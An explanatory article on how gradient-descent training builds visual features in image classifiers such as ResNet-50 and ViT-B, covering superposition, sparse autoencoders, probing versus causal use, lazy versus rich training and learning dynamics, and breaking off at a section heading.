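# How parameter optimisation shapes what large image classifiers learn to perceive

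## What is a visual feature, and what does training adjust?

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a photograph and returns a score for each entry on a fixed list of categories, such as "tabby cat", "teapot" or "freight car". Since about 2012, the most accurate classifiers have been neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose result depends on millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers choose the form of the arithmetic, but an automatic procedure called training sets the numbers by reducing the network's errors on labelled photographs. The patterns the network responds to, such as fur, wheels or curved edges, also result from training rather than from engineers' instructions. Saying that a classifier "perceives" a pattern is shorthand for saying that the pattern's presence in an image changes the network's internal activity, and perhaps its answer.

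Two networks serve as running examples. ResNet-50, which researchers at Microsoft published in 2015, has about 25.6 million adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. ViT-B, the "base" size of the Vision Transformer that Google researchers published in 2020, has about 86 million. Researchers usually train both on ImageNet, a collection of photographs from the web that people sorted into categories. Its most used version has 1,000 categories, more than a hundred of which are dog breeds. It contains about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, which researchers hold back to measure accuracy.

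### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph reaches the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. At the common size of 224 by 224 pixels that makes 150,528 numbers. A layer turns one list of numbers into another. Each unit (or neuron) in a simple layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant. It then commonly replaces a negative result with zero, a step called ReLU:

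$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The result is large when the inputs are high where the weights are positive and low where the weights are negative. So a unit's weights act as a template, and its activity measures how well the input matches it.

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which means it slides small templates across the image. Its first layer has 64 templates, each covering 7 by 7 pixels in three colour channels, for a total of 9,408 weights. Later layers slide templates over the output of earlier ones, and the last stage condenses the image into 2,048 numbers.

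ViT-B, in its common "/16" version, instead cuts the image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each into a list of 768 numbers, called a token. It adds one more token, the class token (CLS), which it uses at the end to classify the image. Twelve layers then update the tokens. In each layer, an attention step copies information between tokens, and a second step transforms each token separately. Both steps add their results to each token's running list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream.

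Both networks end with a layer that computes 1,000 class scores, also called logits. A standard formula converts the scores $s$ into probabilities that sum to one, and the loss measures how badly the network did on an image whose correct class is $y$:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad L = -\ln p_y$$

If the network spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 classes, the loss is about 6.9. It falls to 0.69 when the correct class gets half the probability and to 0.01 when it gets 99%.

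### Two loops of optimisation

Training lowers the loss by changing the weights. For each weight, an algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient: how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The update rule is then

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient.

If a weight is 0.200, its gradient is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, the rule subtracts 0.05 and lowers the weight to 0.150, because a positive gradient means that a larger weight would increase the loss. The same rule updates all 25.6 million weights of ResNet-50 at once. Computing the gradient over all 1.28 million images for every step would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small batch. With 256 images in a batch, one pass through ImageNet (an epoch) takes about 5,000 updates, and a traditional run of 90 epochs takes about 450,000. Other optimisers, such as Adam,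 rescale the gradient before the subtraction. The rule contains no reference to fur or wheels, and showing how it still builds detectors for them from random starting weights requires a separate calculation.

That is the inner loop. In the outer loop, people choose the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs, optimiser and ways of cropping or distorting the training images. These training settings are called hyperparameters, and a full set of them is a training recipe. People pick a recipe, train a network, measure its accuracy on held-out images, then change something and train again, keeping what scored better. They make these changes without using a gradient. Each step requires a training run, so the outer loop takes far fewer steps than the inner loop, but it continues across laboratories and years because most projects start from a recipe that worked for somebody else.

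A small project illustrates both loops. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) took ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, and trained it further to recognise 70 families of aircraft. The optimiser changed the weights, starting from a learning rate of 0.00005 with 32 images per batch. Sharma kept the version from epoch 12, which had the highest accuracy on validation images, and it identified 92.2% of the test images correctly. Choosing that version was part of the outer loop. Sharma chose it by validation accuracy alone, so the network's internal patterns affected the choice only through their effect on accuracy.

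### Features as units and as directions

A feature is a pattern in the image that a network's internal activity indicates. In the simplest case, a single unit is active when the pattern, such as whiskers, is present and quiet otherwise. More generally, a feature corresponds to a direction. The 768 numbers of a ViT-B token define a point in a 768-dimensional space, and "whiskers" can be a direction in that space, defined by a particular mixture of those numbers. The feature's strength is how far the point lies along that direction. An image's representation at a layer is the whole pattern of activity it produces there.

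Many units respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these units polysemantic. A unit can be polysemantic even when the network keeps its features separate. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example in which two features are stored along two directions, one for each unit, and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. Each unit now responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost.

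Something else happens when there are more features than dimensions. A 768-dimensional space holds at most 768 directions at right angles to each other, so any further feature must overlap with some of the others. Shi and colleagues define superposition by two conditions: the feature directions overlap, and a single decoder (a rule for reading features back out) can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy. The smallest case puts two features into one number. Let each feature be 1 when present and 0 when absent, and store

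$$h = f_1 - f_2.$$

A positive $h$ means the first feature is present, and a negative $h$ means the second is. The scheme fails only when both occur together, because they cancel to zero, the same result as when neither is present. If each occurs independently with probability $p$, a ReLU decoder recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, about 95% at $p = 0.05$ and 99% at $p = 0.01$. Three features fit into two dimensions similarly, with their directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active, it produces negative signals along the other two directions, and a ReLU sets these to zero. If all three are active at equal strength, they cancel to zero.

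So superposition is useful when features are rare, as many visual features are. Most photographs, for example, contain no whiskers or typewriter keys. The overlap between features can also be slight. By a classical bound that the survey restates, 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions must include a pair with an overlap of at least about 0.036, where 1 means the same direction. The largest overlap in a real network may be higher.

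The idea that a feature is a direction is best treated as a working approximation, because the algebra is more settled than how much of it carries over to real classifiers. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which introduced the current form of the idea, studied tiny ReLU networks and says it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Later evidence from vision complicates the idea that these directions are nearly independent. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) extracted a dictionary of 32,000 visual concepts from DINOv2, a vision network trained without class labels. The dictionary's directions started at random and became more alike than those in a maximally spread-out set would be. The paper takes this as one sign that features may occupy bounded regions around typical examples instead of unlimited straight lines.

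### How researchers read features

Feature visualisation keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient to change the pixels of a synthetic image until a chosen unit or direction is as active as possible. The resulting image shows a pattern that activates the feature, but it may not resemble any photograph, and it does not show how the feature behaves on ordinary images. The method also suits some networks better than others. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) prefer real images for vision transformers because earlier work had found optimised ones less effective and harder to interpret.

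A more direct method is to run many photographs through the network and look at those that activate the feature most. This needs no special mathematics and often gives an immediate guess at what the feature represents, though the guess covers only its strongest activations. In early layers, even the top images can mislead because a feature may respond to a single patch, so Kim and colleagues display the patch as well as the image. One of Sharma's aircraft features mostly marked rear landing gear but also responded to engines, and all 50 of its strongest patches came from Boeing 737s. The pictures alone aren't enough to decide whether to call that feature "landing gear" or "Boeing 737".

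A linear probe tests for a property that a person has chosen in advance, such as the number of objects in an image. The researcher fits a linear predictor to a layer's activity and tests it on new images. High accuracy shows that the layer contains the information in an easily readable form, but the information can also be present when accuracy is low. In the one-number example above, no linear predictor recovers more than half of a feature's variance, however rare the features are, while the ReLU decoder recovers nearly all of it. Because the researcher built the probe, its success is not evidence that any later layer uses the same information.

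Sparse autoencoders do without a list of properties. A second, smaller network learns to describe the activity $x$ of a layer with a large set of candidate features $z$, of which only a few may be active at once, and to rebuild the activity from them:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

TopK keeps the few largest values and sets the rest to zero. Sharma's version used a penalty on activity instead of TopK, expanded 768 numbers into 8,192 features and preserved 99.8% of the variance. Good reconstruction does not establish that the features are interpretable. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a dictionary can be large, sparse and nearly free of overlap without any guarantee that its entries match human concepts. In their experiments on vision models, the standard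 measures of interpretability did not correlate with one another or with a test of how well a written description predicts a feature's activity. Shi and colleagues report that, on several common evaluations, autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones.

None of these methods tests whether the network uses what they find. Testing that requires removing something and seeing whether accuracy falls. Blurring or covering a cue in the image measures its effect on the answer directly, but it also removes everything else in that patch, and the altered image is unlike those in training. Switching off a feature inside the network is more precise, but if several features hold the same evidence, removing one may change nothing.

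Sharma ran both tests on eight hand-picked features. Blurring the area around a feature's strongest patch changed the predicted aircraft in 22.0% of cases, against 4.5% for a random area of the same image. Switching off the feature everywhere in the image changed no predictions. It lowered the correct class's score by an average of 0.098, compared with 4.5 for blurring. The comparison is uneven because the blurred area covered up to 9 of the network's 49 image positions. Still, the features were strongest in parts of the image that mattered to the prediction, though no single one of the eight determined it.

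### Present is not the same as used

A network's reliance on a feature is how much its accuracy depends on that feature, and showing reliance takes more than finding the feature in the network. Shi and colleagues set out six levels of claim, starting with the lowest. The first is that some decoder can extract the information from the network's activity, and the second is that a decoder of a stated type can do so accurately. The third requires recovering the feature's actual direction, and the fourth requires that a reconstruction can replace the original activity without changing the network's behaviour. The fifth, which is the first to involve an intervention, requires that changing the feature changes the behaviour in the expected way. The sixth requires that the explanation predict results that were not used to fit it. A claim of reliance needs at least the fifth level, so a successful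 probe, which supports only the lower levels, is not enough to establish it.

The gap between the levels is measurable in ViT-B. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a version with 32-pixel patches to count from one to ten black squares and rectangles until it made no errors. They then fitted linear probes for the count at every layer. To test separately whether the network used this information, they ran it on an image with one object and on the same image with two, copied one token's activity from the second run into the first, and checked whether the answer changed from "one" to "two".

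The two tests disagreed in both directions. In the last layers, probes read the correct count from the object patches with over 90% accuracy, but transplanting those patches did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the object patches, but transplanting them changed the answer, even though the transplanted object was present in both images. Similarly, the class token's count was readable by the middle layers but affected the output only near the end. The pattern held over 20 pairs of images. Although the experiment covers only one network on artificial pictures, that is enough to show that a network does not always use information that a probe can read. The paper's account of how attention moves the count is preliminary.

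The same thing happens outside vision, in transformers that process strings of nested brackets. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found that probes could read the nesting depth, the distance between brackets and the most recent unclosed bracket. Removing the first two from the activity had almost no effect on performance, whereas blocking attention to the unclosed bracket made performance collapse. For image classifiers, *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) found that contributions to the output in ViT-B are sparser than activity, which suggests that much of the activity for a given image matters little to the answer.

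### What the features look like, layer by layer

The most complete catalogue of transformer features so far is by Kim and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025). They trained sparse autoencoders on each layer of three networks: a ViT trained on class labels, DINOv2, and CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions. They then annotated 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in total. In every layer, both the researchers and 16 outside participants judged the autoencoder features more interpretable than single units in a blind comparison.

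The catalogued features become more complex with depth. Those in the early layers mostly detect colours, lines and other patterns that fit inside one patch. One first-layer feature detects an L-shaped corner only when the corner lines up with the grid of patches, and doesn't respond when the grid cuts the same corner in two. Deeper features draw on more of the image. One in the sixth layer responds to the foreheads of many different animals, and those towards the end respond to whole objects and narrow categories. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret, with features for things like the gap between two objects or the vanishing point of a perspective.

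Some types of feature come in families. The second layer has curve detectors, each tuned to one angle, which together cover all angles. Each position detector responds to a particular row, column or patch, whatever the image shows, and together they cover the full grid. Convolutional networks also contain curve detectors, which seem to arise in a similar way. Contrasts in colour combine into a line detector, lines combine into a curve, and curves and lines combine into a more complex curve. Since convolutional networks and transformers do quite different arithmetic, the resemblance suggests that the images and the task account for some of what a network extracts, though it doesn't show how much.

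Kim and colleagues also used gradients to estimate how strongly each feature influences those in the next layer. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the strongest features in layers 0 to 5 respond to green. Features for round shapes appear at layer 6, and features for round fruit by layer 8. At layer 9, a feature that responds only to Granny Smiths appears and dominates the final decision. For a tabby cat, the sequence begins with features for fur texture and whiskers, followed by the eye at layer 8 and the face and stripes at layer 9.

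These traces were tested by intervention, so they are more than descriptions of images. When only the selected features operated, they preserved 94.1% of the ViT's preference for the correct class, averaged over selections of different sizes, compared with 30.2% for randomly chosen features. The selected features preserved 85.1% for DINOv2 and 82.3% for CLIP. The method simplifies considerably by averaging each feature over all patches and bypassing the attention mechanism, so it does not show how information travels from one part of the image to another.

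Kim and colleagues traced the deciding feature for the class "freight car" to three others: a container, wheels and graffiti. Freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti, so it helps predict the label, but plenty of graffiti elsewhere is not on trains. They switched off one such misleading feature in each of seven classes. The network's ability to tell real members of a class from images with only the misleading cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and overall accuracy hardly changed (0.849 to 0.848). Sharma's single features had shown no such effect on predictions. The choice of test images may explain part of the difference, because an aircraft photograph contains many cues, while an image of graffiti without a train contains few others that the network can use.

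## How does gradient descent build a visual feature from random weights?

One class score and one filter (another name for a convolutional network's sliding template) are enough to work through the update rule by hand. Let the filter look at a single patch of pixels, $x$, and let the network answer one question, such as "cat or not?". The score is the match between filter and patch, $s = w \cdot x$, and with only two possible answers the formula for the probability of "cat" becomes

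$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}.$$

Write $y = 1$ for a cat and $y = 0$ for anything else. The loss is the same as before, and its slope with respect to the score works out as $p - y$. The slope of the score with respect to the weights is the patch $x$ itself. The gradient is the product of the two, so with learning rate $\eta$ the update is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta\,(y - p)\,x.$$

Each update therefore adds the patch to the filter, scaled by the prediction error $y - p$. The error is positive if the model gave a cat too low a probability of being a cat, and negative if it gave something else too high a probability, in which case the update subtracts the patch. After any number of steps, the filter equals its random starting values plus a weighted sum of training patches.

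Here is one step of gradient descent on two-by-two patches of pixels, where 1 is bright and 0 is dark. The "yes" patch has a bright left column and the "no" patch has a bright top row. With the starting weights below, the network gives them probabilities of 0.525 and 0.500 of being "yes", so the errors are +0.475 and −0.500. The learning rate is 0.4.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
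|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Change from the "yes" patch | +0.19 | 0 | +0.19 | 0 |
| Change from the "no" patch | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights after one step | 0.09 | −0.30 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

The top-left pixel is bright in both patches, so the two changes to its weight nearly cancel. The bottom-left weight rises because that pixel is bright only in the "yes" patch, and the top-right weight falls because that pixel is bright only in the other. The bottom-right pixel is dark in both, so its weight keeps its random value. After this single step, the filter has begun to respond more to what separates the classes than to what they share, and the probabilities are now 0.57 and 0.45.

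Early in training, when every probability is close to one half, the errors are all about the same size, so the filter moves along the difference between the average "yes" patch and the average "no" patch. Birchfield (2026) checks this in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, lecture notes whose preface credits an AI model with most of the writing. On a toy problem with two clusters of points, gradient descent started from random weights and ended 2.2 degrees from the direction a person would pick by looking at the cluster averages. Later in training, the errors on easy examples shrink towards zero, so the hard examples supply most of each update.

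### Why one filter is not enough, and why the start must be random

A filter that develops from the difference between class averages can't pick up a pattern if those averages are the same. Birchfield's notes include a case in which one class fills a disk and the other forms a ring around it. Both classes have the same centre, so the updates cancel. A single unit's weights shrank almost to zero and its accuracy was 50%, although an exhaustive search found a straight line with 74% accuracy.

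Adding a layer of hidden units solves the problem. Suppose the network has several filters $w_j$, applies each at every position $i$ of the image, passes the matches through a ReLU and adds up the results with outgoing weights $v_j$. The same derivation then gives

$$w_j \leftarrow w_j + \eta\,(y - p)\,v_j \sum_{i\,:\,w_j \cdot x_i > 0} x_i.$$

The sum now contains only the patches to which the filter already responds, because ReLU blocks the gradient from the others. The outgoing weight $v_j$ also multiplies the sum, so its sign determines whether the filter moves towards patches from cats or away from them. Both the selection of patches and the sign of $v_j$ depend on the random starting values. A filter that starts with a weak response to diagonal edges gets its updates from patches that contain them, which strengthens the response if those edges are useful, while a filter with different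 starting values gets its updates from different patches.

The filter learns a pattern regardless of where in the image it occurs, because the sum over positions combines patches from the whole image in one shared set of weights. The same rule applies in deeper layers, except that the error arrives through all the layers above and $x_i$ is the activity of the layer below, so a unit there adds up combinations of edges and curves instead of pixels.

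If all the weights start at zero, the hidden units are identical. Birchfield trained four such units on the ring and disk for 3,000 passes, and their weights stayed at zero while accuracy remained at 50%. With small random starting weights, four units reached 100% accuracy in each of five runs. With three units, accuracy ranged from 72.5% to 100%, so whether training found the solution at that size depended on the random starting weights.

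### Strong patterns grow first

The update rule shows which way a filter moves, but not how long a pattern takes to appear. The standard model for studying this timing is a two-layer network without ReLU, which computes $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$. It can represent only what a single linear layer can, but it learns differently. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved its training dynamics exactly in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013).

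The correlations between pixels and labels in the training set can be split into components. Each component pairs one pattern of pixels with one pattern of class scores, and its strength $s$ measures how strongly the two go together. For example, a fur-like pattern that occurs with all the mammal classes might form a strong component, while a pattern that separates two similar dog breeds might form a weak one.

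Consider a single component, with one weight $b$ for it in the first layer and one weight $c$ in the second. The network has learned the amount $a = bc$, and the squared error is $\tfrac12(s - bc)^2$. Gradient descent with small steps changes the two weights at the rates

$$\frac{db}{dt} = c\,(s - a), \qquad \frac{dc}{dt} = b\,(s - a).$$

Time $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. By the product rule, $a$ changes at the rate $(b^2 + c^2)(s - a)$. If the two layers start equal, $b^2$ and $c^2$ both equal $a$, and so

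$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a), \qquad a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st}}{e^{2st} - 1 + s/a_0},$$

where $a_0$ is the small amount present at the start by chance. The factor $s - a$ is the remaining error. The factor $a$ is there because each layer receives its gradient through the other, so as long as both are small, neither moves much. Growth is slow at first, then rapid, and slow again as the error runs out.

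If a strong component with $s = 3$ and a weak one with $s = 1$ both start at $a_0 = 0.001$, the strong one reaches half its final size at $t = 1.33$, when the weak one has reached only 1.4% of its own. The weak one reaches half at $t = 3.45$. With a learning rate of 0.01, these times correspond to about 133 and 345 steps. In a single-layer network starting from zero, by contrast, each component follows $da/dt = s - a$, so both reach half their final size at the same time, $t = 0.69$.

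| Time | Strong component, two layers | Weak component, two layers | Either component, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.7% | 63% |
| 2 | 98% | 5% | 86% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 29% | 95% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 75% | 98% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 96% | 99% |

The order comes from stacking layers, since the data and the final answer are the same in both cases. A third layer spreads the components' learning times further apart. The same calculation gives $da/dt = 3a^{4/3}(s - a)$, and from the same $a_0$ the strong component reaches half its final value at about $t = 3.1$ and the weak one at about $t = 9.1$.

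The exact solution needs several assumptions. The starting weights are small, equal in size across the layers and already aligned with the components, so that the components grow without interfering with each other. Each training step is small and uses the whole training set. The inputs are whitened, meaning the pixel values have equal variance and are uncorrelated. Photographs don't meet this last condition, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) analyse a related linear network without whitening. In that network, a component's growth rate is proportional to its strength in the images multiplied by its strength in the labels, so a pattern that varies a lot from image to image grows faster at first than an equally predictive pattern that varies less.

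The equations also assume plain gradient descent. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) explain in *To Use or not to Use Muon* that all components of the same linear network grow at the same speed under a simplified version of the optimiser Muon. Testing whether real image networks learn in the predicted order requires experiments that replace these components with features people can measure.

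### When training leaves the features alone

A network can fit its training data with almost no change to its features. In this "lazy" training, the weights stay close to their starting values and the hidden layers keep computing roughly the same random features. In "rich" training, also called feature learning, the hidden representation changes to suit the task.

The two weights $b$ and $c$ show how this comes about. Their rates of change imply that $c^2 - b^2$ never changes during training. Call this constant difference $\lambda$. The growth equation then becomes

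$$\frac{da}{dt} = \sqrt{\lambda^2 + 4a^2}\;(s - a).$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is the equation from before. Suppose instead that the first layer starts much larger than the second, with $b = 3.16$ and $c$ close to zero, so that $\lambda = -10$. The square root then stays near 10 throughout, and both components reach half their final value at almost the same time, about $t = 0.07$. While the network learns the strong component, $b$ rises only 4%, from 3.16 to 3.29, and nearly all the learning happens in the second layer. In the earlier example with $\lambda = 0$, $b$ grew from 0.03 to 1.73, about 55 times its starting size. Both cases reach the same final answer, but only the one with $\lambda = 0$ builds a feature.

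Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solve the full matrix version of this problem. Their solutions show that even small starting weights can produce lazy training if one layer's weights are much larger than the other's. Earlier work had mostly treated the overall size of the starting weights as the deciding factor, with large weights producing lazy training and small ones rich training. Dominé and colleagues also show that LeCun initialisation, a common way of setting starting weights, comes close to satisfying their assumption about the layers when the network is wide.

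The overall size of the starting weights affects how much they must change, relative to their size, during training. If $b$ and $c$ both start at 10, their product is 100, and each needs to change by only half a percent to raise it by 1. If both start at 0.03, they must grow more than thirtyfold to reach a product of 1. Engineers can't choose tiny weights, though, because an untrained deep network would then lose the signal from the image. Birchfield passed random data through 20 ReLU layers of 256 units each. With random weights of standard deviation $\sqrt{1/n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to a unit, the variance of the activity fell to about 0.0000003. With $\sqrt{2/n}$, the usual choice for ReLU networks, it was 1.3. Standard starting weights preserve the signal, but nobody chose them for their effect on feature learning.

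Real image classifiers can also train lazily. A method from Chizat and colleagues (2019) moves training between the lazy and rich regimes by rescaling the network's output by a single factor. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to two convolutional networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, trained on small photographs. Test accuracy rose during training in both regimes, even where the weights barely moved, so good accuracy alone is weak evidence that a network has built new features.

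Chou and colleagues measure the representation instead of the weights. They treat the last-layer activity for each class as a cloud of points, project the clouds at random into a smaller space, and find the fewest dimensions that keep them separable. Needing fewer dimensions means the classes are better separated. This measure improved more during training as the scale factor moved the network towards the rich end. They also found distinct stages of training and different ways of separating the clouds, which the word "rich" does not distinguish. Their complaint about the term seems fair, because "rich" indicates that the features changed but gives little information about what they became.

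### From a pattern to a consistent direction

A shape detector should work on both red and blue objects. The change in the network's activity from a red sphere to a red cube should therefore point in the same direction as the change from a blue sphere to a blue cube. Yang and colleagues call this agreement "abstraction" and measure it by $\alpha$, the cosine of the angle between the two changes, which is 1 when they are parallel and 0 when they are at right angles.

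The score helps predict how well a linear probe transfers to new conditions. Suppose a probe learns shape from red objects only and then has to classify blue ones. If the blue shapes are far enough apart that a perfectly aligned probe would misclassify 2.3% of them, their formula gives an error rate of 8.1% at $\alpha = 0.7$.

In their linear network, $\alpha$ has an exact solution over the whole of training. The obstacle to perfect agreement is any pattern that depends on the combination of shape and colour, such as one shared by red cubes and blue spheres only. Let $\nu_x$ be the strength of that combined pattern relative to shape in the images, and $\nu_y$ the same ratio in the labels. After long training,

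$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}.$$

One simulation uses $\nu_x = 0.39$ and $\nu_y = 0.08$, which correspond to scores of 0.44 for the raw images and 0.85 for the labels. The network ends in between, at 0.70. If the labels contain no combined pattern, as with separate labels for shape and colour, $\nu_y$ is zero and the linear network ends with perfect agreement.

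The scale of the starting weights affects how $\alpha$ changes during training, but not its final value. When shape dominates the combined pattern, as in this example, $\alpha$ first rises above its final value and then falls back. The peak gets closer to 1 as the starting weights shrink toward zero, and the time spent near it grows logarithmically. A training run of fixed length may therefore stop while the network still looks perfectly abstract, although more training would lower the score. The rise and fall fits the growth equation above, because the shape component is stronger and grows first, while the combined pattern grows later and reduces the alignment.

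Each added layer moves the final layer's score further from the images' score and closer to the labels' score. With the same two ratios, eight hidden layers would raise the final score from 0.70 to 0.83. Within one network, later layers score higher than earlier ones.

Yang and colleagues tested these predictions on small ResNets, which violate most of the theory's assumptions. The images, from the computer-generated 3dshapes dataset, showed red or blue cubes and spheres, with the floor, walls, size and viewing angle varied at random. They trained 20 networks from different random seeds in every condition. As they raised the variance of the starting weights from 0.03 to 30, the highest abstraction reached during training fell. Going from two to eight residual blocks raised the final abstraction score, and in the eight-block networks abstraction increased from layer to layer. The curves moved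 in the predicted direction but did not match the linear formulas.

ReLU is one reason to expect a mismatch. For wide two-layer networks with ReLU, the theory predicts that the images matter more and the labels less. Even noise-free labels guarantee perfect agreement only if the combined pattern is no stronger than shape in the images themselves. The theory also predicts that the nonlinear step tends to weaken the agreement present just before it. This prediction also held in DINOv3, a much larger model. Yang and colleagues replaced the nonlinear step with a copy of its input, one layer at a time. For each of the 24 layers, the shape score measured after that layer stayed the same or rose.

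### Reading the filters from the network's sensitivity

Linear networks yield formulas, but a description of feature learning should also apply to networks that have no exact solution. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models*, propose one that uses only the finished network's response to small changes in its input. For each training image $x_i$, take the gradient of the output $f$ with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. It lists how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Multiplying this list by itself to make a table of all pairs, and averaging over images, gives the average gradient outer product:

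$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}.$$

If the output depends only on the first of two pixels, with slope 2, $M$ has a 4 in its first diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere. The proposal is that training makes $W^\top W$ proportional to $M$ or to a power of $M$, where $W$ is the first layer's weight matrix and $W^\top W$ measures how strongly the layer's filters respond to each input direction. The proposal also covers later layers, with the activity entering the layer in place of the pixels.

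In the two-layer linear network, the relation follows from the algebra. When both layers start equal, a component of learned size $a$ has first-layer weight $b = \sqrt{a}$, so $W^\top W$ contains $a$. The output changes by $a$ per unit of that pattern, so $M$ contains $a^2$. $W^\top W$ therefore matches the square root of $M$ throughout training. At $t = 1.33$ in the earlier example, the first layer's entry for the strong pattern is about 100 times that for the weak one, but by the end it is only three times as large.

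The account predicts that training strengthens whatever input directions the output is sensitive to, whether they belong to the object or to something that accompanies it, such as graffiti on freight cars. It also predicts that a model can learn features without backpropagation through hidden layers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this second prediction with kernel machines, an older type of model that compares inputs by a fixed measure of similarity. They fitted one, computed $M$ from it, used $M$ to rescale the inputs and fitted it again. Repeating this produced task-specific features in a model that normally has none. They also report that the relation describes features in convolutional networks and transformers.

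However, it doesn't fully explain how features arise, because it relates two properties of the same network that influence each other during training. It also fails in lazy training. In the example with $\lambda = -10$, the output becomes far more sensitive to the strong pattern than to the weak one (the entries of $M$ are 9 and 1), but the first layer's entries for the two patterns end almost equal, at 10.8 and 10.1.

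### What random weights already offer

If random filters already separate the classes to some extent, not all of a trained network's structure is due to training. Running the same measurement on an untrained copy controls for this.

Birchfield compared trained and untrained versions of a small convolutional network for telling cats from cars, using 300 photographs of each for training. The network reduces an image to 16 numbers, and a standard method called t-SNE places images with similar numbers close together on a flat map. An image's nearest neighbour belonged to the same class 78% of the time on the trained network's map and about 62% of the time on the untrained network's map. Guessing would give about 50%, so by this measure random weights supplied roughly 12 of the trained network's 28 percentage points above chance. These figures come from one small network, and reducing 16 numbers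 to two may distort both percentages.

Random filters can do this much because almost any mixture of a photograph's pixels preserves its brightness, colour and coarse texture. The architecture also helps, because sliding a filter across the image and pooling the results discards exact position before any training.

How useful random features appear also depends on how the classifier that tests them is fitted. Lee (2026), in *CETUS*, classified radar images of Titan, Saturn's largest moon, into six types of terrain, such as plains, dunes and lakes. One test used features from an untrained ViT-B with a single random seed. Lee fitted a linear classifier to these features in two ways and scored the results by macro F1, which balances missed examples against false alarms and counts every class equally. The classifier fitted with SGD on the raw features scored 7.97% and put at least 95.77% of each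 test set into a single class. Logistic regression on standardised features scored 27.28% and predicted all six classes.

The transformer was identical in both cases, so the information must already have been there. Rescaling features doesn't change which linear classifiers are possible, but it can make a good one much easier to find. Lee changed the scaling, the optimiser and the regularisation together, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

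The apparent benefit of training depends heavily on the fitting method. DINOv2 beat the untrained transformer by almost 30 points with SGD, but by only 9.5 points with logistic regression. All three pretrained networks still beat the untrained transformer under logistic regression, scoring between 36% and 39%, but so did a combination of hand-designed measurements of brightness and texture, which scored 33.67%. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the untrained network received its images in a different format and a different random seed might have changed its score.

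Comparisons with the brain have a similar problem. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared small convolutional networks with scans of people's V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input. An untrained network with chance-level accuracy (10% on ten classes) matched V1 better than a trained one with 75% accuracy, although the untrained network's correlation was only 0.053. The network trained by backpropagation was the better match for LOC, an area involved in recognising objects.

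The V1 result depends on how "untrained" is defined. These networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale activity using averages collected during training. An untrained network has none, so in the published comparison its normalisation layers left activity unchanged, while those in every trained network rescaled it. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) added a network with random weights whose normalisation layers had first collected averages from 50 batches of images. As its full title states, which network wins depends on whether the untrained network has these averages.

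## In what order do features appear during training?

A linear network learns strong patterns first, and an equation gives the timing. ResNet-50 has no ready-made list of patterns, so researchers have to extract its features before they can ask when each one appeared. Fel, Béthune and colleagues did this for 10,000 features of one ResNet-50 in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (NeurIPS 2024).

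They trained the network on ImageNet for 90 epochs and reached 78.9% accuracy on the validation set. Their features are directions in the last layer before the class scores, found with a dictionary method that has the same purpose as a sparse autoencoder. The method learned ten directions per class and rebuilt the layer's activity by adding up non-negative amounts of them. The rebuilt activity led to the same prediction as the original more than 99% of the time.

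### A score for complexity

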